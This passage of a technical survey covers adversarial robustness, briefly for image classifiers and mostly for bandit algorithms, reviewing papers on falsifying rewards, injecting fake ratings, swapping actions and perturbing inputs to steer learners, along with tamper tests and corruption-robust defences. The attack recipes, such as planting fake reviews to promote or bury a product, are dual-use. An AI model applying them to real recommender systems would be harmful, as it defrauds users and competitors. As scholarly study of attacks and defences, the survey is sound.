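| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

Networks trained with BETA barely declined in robustness, and Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from giving the attacker the wrong objective. The evidence covers one network design and one dataset. BETA's advantage is small with early stopping, and it needs about nine times as many gradient computations per attack step because it tries every wrong class. The baseline also looks weak, since the conventionally trained network scored 46.74% at its best point under 10 steps of PGD, while Rice and colleagues had reached about 53% with the same design in a similar test.

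When used to test trained networks, BETA came within 0.03 to 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine leading defences, using only 30 steps. Targeted Auto-PGD, which also uses differences between logits, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine. The attacker's objective matters more for some networks than for others, as the original AutoAttack tests had already shown for Auto-PGD's two losses.

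## Attacks on the feedback of bandit algorithms

In an adversarial bandit problem, the learner receives the rewards it sees. In a third setting, an attacker falsifies the rewards before the learner sees them, usually to make it choose one particular arm, called the target. For example, a seller might use fake clicks or reviews to make a shopping site keep recommending one product.

### Steering a standard learner

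In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Kwang-Sung Jun and colleagues attacked two common algorithms for arms whose rewards follow fixed distributions. One, ε-greedy, usually chooses the arm with the highest average reward so far and occasionally a random arm. The other, UCB (upper confidence bound), chooses the arm with the highest value of

μ̂ᵢ + 3σ · √( log t / Nᵢ )

where μ̂ᵢ is the average reward of arm i so far, Nᵢ is how often the learner has chosen it, t is the round and σ measures the noise in the rewards. The second term favours arms that the learner has seldom tried.

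In each round, the attacker sees the chosen arm and its true reward, then reports the reward minus some amount α to the learner. An attack succeeds if the learner chooses the attacker's target arm in all but a vanishing share of the T rounds, while the total change to the rewards, measured as the sum of |α| over all rounds, grows more slowly than T.

If the attacker raised the target arm's rewards, it would have to alter the reward in nearly every round once the attack worked, because the learner would keep choosing the target. Lowering the other arms' rewards requires little total change, because the learner soon stops choosing those arms. The attack therefore leaves the target's rewards unaltered and keeps every other arm's average reported reward at or below a ceiling slightly under the target's average. Suppose the ceiling is 0.3 and another arm gives a reward of 1 on each of its first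 two tries. If the first reward is left unaltered, the two reported rewards can add up to at most 0.6, so the attacker reports the second as −0.4, a change of 1.4.

Jun and colleagues proved that, with high probability, UCB under attack chooses arms other than the target at most

(K − 1) · ( 2 + (9σ²/Δ₀²) · log T )

times, where K is the number of arms and Δ₀ is an extra margin that the attacker leaves below the target's average. With two arms and σ = Δ₀ = 0.1, this is about 147 times in 10 million rounds, and ten times as many rounds would add only about 21. The total cost also grows in proportion to log T. In a simulation of 10 million rounds, UCB chose the other arm only twice under attack, whereas without the attack it chose the target only 156 times. The attack on ε-greedy raised the number of target choices from 6 to 9,994 out of 10,000.

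Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, studied an attacker who cannot change the rewards but can secretly swap the chosen arm for another. Whenever UCB chooses an arm other than the target, the attacker substitutes the arm that looks worst so far. The attack also needs only about log T swaps, but it fails if the target is the worst arm, because no swap can then make the other arms look worse than the target.

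### Fake records and a test for tampering

An attacker on a site that collects star ratings can't report a reward of −0.4 or rewrite the ratings of thousands of real customers. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) therefore considered an attacker who can only add fake records with valid ratings. If a rival restaurant has 100 ratings averaging 4 stars, 100 fake one-star ratings lower its average to 2.5. They also shrink the bonus that UCB adds for uncertainty, which makes UCB less likely to try the restaurant again. The number of fake records needed grows only with log T, provided that the target's true average is well above the lowest possible rating.

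If the target is nearly as bad as the scale allows, the attacker has to praise it as well. Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, worked out the cheapest attack on UCB for someone who must plant all the records before the system starts. Genuine bad ratings gradually dilute the fake praise, so the number of records rises to about

3 · ( 9σ²(K − 1) · T² · log T / 4R² )^(1/3)

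where R is the range of possible ratings. About two-thirds of these records praise the target and the rest disparage its rivals. With ten arms, ratings from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and a million rounds, the formula gives roughly 124,000 records, which an operator might well notice.

An operator can also test for altered rewards. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) describes a test based on the fact that an arm's running average should settle down if its rewards come from one distribution. The test computes a confidence interval around the average after each try and raises an alarm if an arm's intervals have no point in common. In the two-try example above, with two arms, σ = 0.1 and a 5% limit on false alarms, the intervals are 0.69 to 1.31 after the first reward and 0.05 to 0.55 after the second. These don't overlap, so the test would detect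 the attack after the second reward.

Whether an attacker can evade this test depends on luck. If the first reward from a rival arm is far enough above the target arm's true average, no attack on UCB can succeed undetected with little manipulation of the rewards. If that first reward is low, a stealthy attack can work. Wang and colleagues also constructed other, more random learners on which stealthy attacks almost always succeed.

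### Attacking a learner built for adversaries

The test for tampering works only if rewards come from a fixed distribution, and in adversarial bandits they do not. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, by Yuzhe Ma and Zhijin Zhou, studies a problem with two adversaries. The first is the environment, which fixes a loss between 0 and 1 for every arm and round in advance and may choose these losses to maximize the learner's regret. The second is an attacker who sees the chosen arm and its loss, and can replace that loss with any value from 0 to 1. The attacker doesn't know the future losses or the learner's algorithm, but does know how fast the learner's regret can grow.

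The simplest attack reports the target's loss truthfully and every other arm's loss as 1. The learner sees only the loss of the arm it chooses, so it cannot distinguish this from an environment in which all the other arms really do have a loss of 1. An algorithm such as Exp3 guarantees low regret for any losses, and that includes the falsified ones. If the target's true loss is always at most 1 − ρ, each choice of another arm adds at least ρ to the regret on the falsified losses. Therefore

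expected choices of other arms ≤ regret bound / ρ

If the regret bound is 10,000 for a million rounds and ρ = 0.5, the learner chooses arms other than the attacker's target at most 20,000 times on average. The attacker changes the feedback by at most 1 each time, so the expected total change is at most 20,000. A learner with a better regret guarantee is easier to attack and requires less total change, because it moves more quickly to whichever arm looks best.

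Ma and Zhou tested this with two arms. The target arm's loss was always 0.5, and the other arm's was always 0. Over a million rounds, Exp3 chose the target 98.5% of the time under attack, compared with 1.5% without it. The attacker changed the losses by a total of about 14,500.

If the target's true loss is always 1, the attacker must also lower it, and must then pay in almost every round. Ma and Zhou keep this affordable by letting the reduction shrink over time. For Exp3, whose regret grows as √T, the best choice is to report a target loss of at most

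1 − t^(−1/4)

in round t. The reduction is 0.1 in round 10,000 and about 0.03 in round 1,000,000. With a target loss of 1 and a loss of 0 for the other arm, Exp3 chose the target in 92.4% of a million rounds, and the attack cost about 114,000. Roughly 76,000 of this came from the 7.6% of rounds in which Exp3 chose the other arm and the attacker changed a 0 to a 1. The rest was the cost of making the target look slightly better than it was. A slower-shrinking reduction, t^(−0.1), raised the target's share to 98.1%, but reductions of that size add up to nearly 280,000 over a million rounds.

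Exp3 incurred about 924,000 in true losses in the 92.4% experiment, but its guarantee still held because it applies to the losses Exp3 received. A defence that restored low regret on the true losses would prevent such damage, but it would not always stop an attacker who only wants to promote an arm. Ma and Zhou give an example in which the better arm has a loss of 1 − 1/√T in every round and the worse arm has a loss of 1. For T = 1,000,000, the losses are 0.999 and 1, so always choosing the worse arm gives a regret of only 1,000. Exp3's bound for two arms is about 3,100, so a learner could meet it without ever choosing the better arm. The arms in this example are almost equally good, but a seller whose product ties with a rival's could still profit from such an attack.

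The same paper tested ExpRb, a variant of Exp3 designed to tolerate tampering up to a fixed attack cost Φ. Its regret bound has an added term proportional to K · Φ · log T. The table shows how often each learner chose the target over a million rounds, and the total attack cost.

| Learner | Target loss 0.5: share | Cost | Target loss 1: share | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 98.5% | 14,500 | 92.4% | 114,000 |
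| ExpRb, Φ = 1,000 | 98.3% | 17,300 | 89.7% | 140,000 |
| ExpRb, Φ ≈ 15,800 | 89.7% | 103,000 | 66.5% | 362,000 |
| ExpRb, Φ ≈ 251,000 | 63.2% | 368,000 | 50.7% | 515,000 |

The attack had to change the feedback more against ExpRb, and it was less effective. In every run, the total change exceeded Φ, the amount ExpRb expected, so none of these runs tests its guarantee. With the largest Φ, the added term in that guarantee is about 7 million before constants, which is meaningless when the total loss cannot exceed a million. In the last row, ExpRb chose the target about as often as a coin toss would, so it may have resisted the attack mostly because it hardly learned at all.

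### Tolerating a bounded amount of corruption

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, wanted a learner that does nearly as well as UCB on honest rewards and gets worse gradually as tampering increases. Their adversary knows the learner's probabilities but must alter the rewards before the learner draws an arm. They measure the total corruption as

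C = Σₜ maxᵢ | altered reward of arm i − true reward of arm i |

Standard algorithms fail because they rely heavily on their first few observations. An algorithm that permanently eliminates arms can discard the best one after an adversary corrupts only about log T early rounds. If the learner knows the total corruption C, it can widen each arm's confidence interval by C/N, where N is the number of times it has tried the arm. With C = 50, this adds 0.5 after 100 tries, so the learner eliminates almost no arms at that stage. After 1,000 tries, it adds only 0.05.

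For an unknown C, Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of an elimination algorithm side by side. The learner consults the slower copies less often. A copy that it consults with probability 1/C receives only about one unit of corruption on average, and when a slow copy eliminates an arm, the faster ones must drop it too. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the extra regret due to corruption is at most

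K · C · Σᵢ 1/Δᵢ

where Δᵢ is the gap between the average rewards of the best arm and arm i. They also proved that regret has to grow roughly in proportion to C for any algorithm whose regret grows only as log T on honest rewards.

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) reduced the extra regret to K · C. Its algorithm, BARBAR, works in increasingly long phases. It chooses apparently bad arms less often but never drops them, and it sets its probabilities using only the previous phase, so early corruption loses its influence. With ten arms, a million rounds and gaps of √(K/T), or about 0.003, one unit of corruption adds 10 to BARBAR's bound and about 31,600 to the earlier one, ignoring constants and logarithms. Regret of about 3,160 is unavoidable on such a problem even without corruption, and corruption adds that much to BARBAR's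 bound only when C reaches about 316.

Neither guarantee covers the attackers described earlier, who see which arm the learner has chosen before they act, so the learner's random choices don't hinder them. To keep the learner away from the best arm, an adversary who acts before the choice must lower that arm's reward in every round, while one who acts afterwards needs to lower it only when the learner chooses that arm. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* adapts earlier results to show that if a learner's regret without an attack is R, an attacker can make its regret grow in proportion to T by changing the rewards by a total of order R.

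That paper also gives defences against attackers who see the chosen arm before they act. If the learner knows a limit C on the attack cost, widening its confidence intervals keeps the extra regret to about K · C, where K is the number of arms. No algorithm can do better in general. If the learner does not know C, the paper's best additive bound has an extra term of K · C². With ten arms and a million rounds, a C of 316 makes this term about a million, which is the most regret the learner could have. BARBAR's extra term for the same C is 3,160, but its bound holds only against an adversary who has to act before the arm is drawn.

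### Attack costs and robust accuracy

An attacker on a classifier may use the full budget ε on every image, and one wrong label counts as a success. In these bandit attacks, the attacker's changes to the feedback are added up over all rounds, and forcing a few wrong choices hardly matters. To succeed, the attacker must control nearly every choice while the average change per round becomes negligible.

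Most claims that a classifier is robust also rest on weaker evidence, namely attacks that failed, whereas bandit researchers can often prove upper and lower bounds on what an attack requires. For example, Ma and Zhou proved that any attack that works without knowing the learner's algorithm must change the losses by a total of at least order √T against some learner whose regret grows as √T. Their simple attack achieves this rate when the target's loss stays below 1 by a fixed margin. Otherwise, the total change their attack makes grows as T^(3/4), and nobody knows whether an attack can succeed with less.

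These proofs depend on their assumptions. BARBAR loses its protection if the attacker can see the chosen arm before corrupting the reward. An operator also rarely knows C, which plays much the same role as ε does for classifiers but depends on how much effort an attacker is willing to make.

### Bandits that use neural networks

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees numbers that describe each option, such as the features of a user and a restaurant, before it chooses. Some learners predict rewards from these numbers with a linear formula, and others use a neural network. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) cites a 2020 proof that an attacker who alters rewards can make a linear learner take almost any desired action, with a total change to the rewards that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. It also notes that defences based on eliminating options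 do not carry over to contextual bandits, because the options can change in every round.

When a bandit algorithm uses a neural network, an attacker can alter the input instead, as in an attack on an image classifier. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) presents such an attack, AdvBandit, for an attacker who sees the inputs and the learner's choices but not its rewards or weights.

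1. Train a substitute network to predict the learner's recent choices, and retrain it regularly as the learner changes.
2. Pick the rounds in which an attack looks most likely to succeed, do damage and escape notice.
3. Use a separate bandit algorithm to decide how much weight to give to success, to keeping the input statistically normal, and to avoiding sudden changes between rounds.
4. Run 100 steps of PGD on the substitute to make a bad option look best, changing each input value by at most 0.3.

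Telikani and Gandomi attacked 200 of 5,000 rounds. Each round offered ten options, only one of which gave a reward. On restaurant data from Yelp, the attack succeeded 78.8% of the time against NeuralUCB, a neural version of UCB, and 66.0% of the time against NeuralTS. NeuralTS chooses partly at random, which gives some protection because this attacker must act before the learner chooses. The attack succeeded 58.2% of the time against RobustBandit and 53.4% against R-NeuralUCB, two learners designed to resist tampering. A stronger attack might succeed more often.

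R-NeuralUCB's regret under attack averaged 673 across three datasets. Each round can add at most 1 to regret, so the attacked rounds directly account for at most 200 of this. The rest must come from ordinary mistakes or from the attacks' lasting effects on what the network learned. The limit of 0.3 is also hard to interpret, because the Yelp inputs are abstract features computed from a table of ratings, and a real attacker might be unable to edit them.

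Telikani and Gandomi also offer a proof that the victim's regret grows by an average of Δ − 2Lε per attack wherever that quantity is positive. Here Δ is the difference in true reward between the best option and the target, and L is the most that the true reward can change per unit of input. But changes of size ε can narrow the difference between two options by at most 2Lε. If Δ is larger than that, a learner that has learned the true rewards still chooses the best option and has no regret. The theorem therefore appears to predict regret in exactly the rounds where a well-trained learner would have none.
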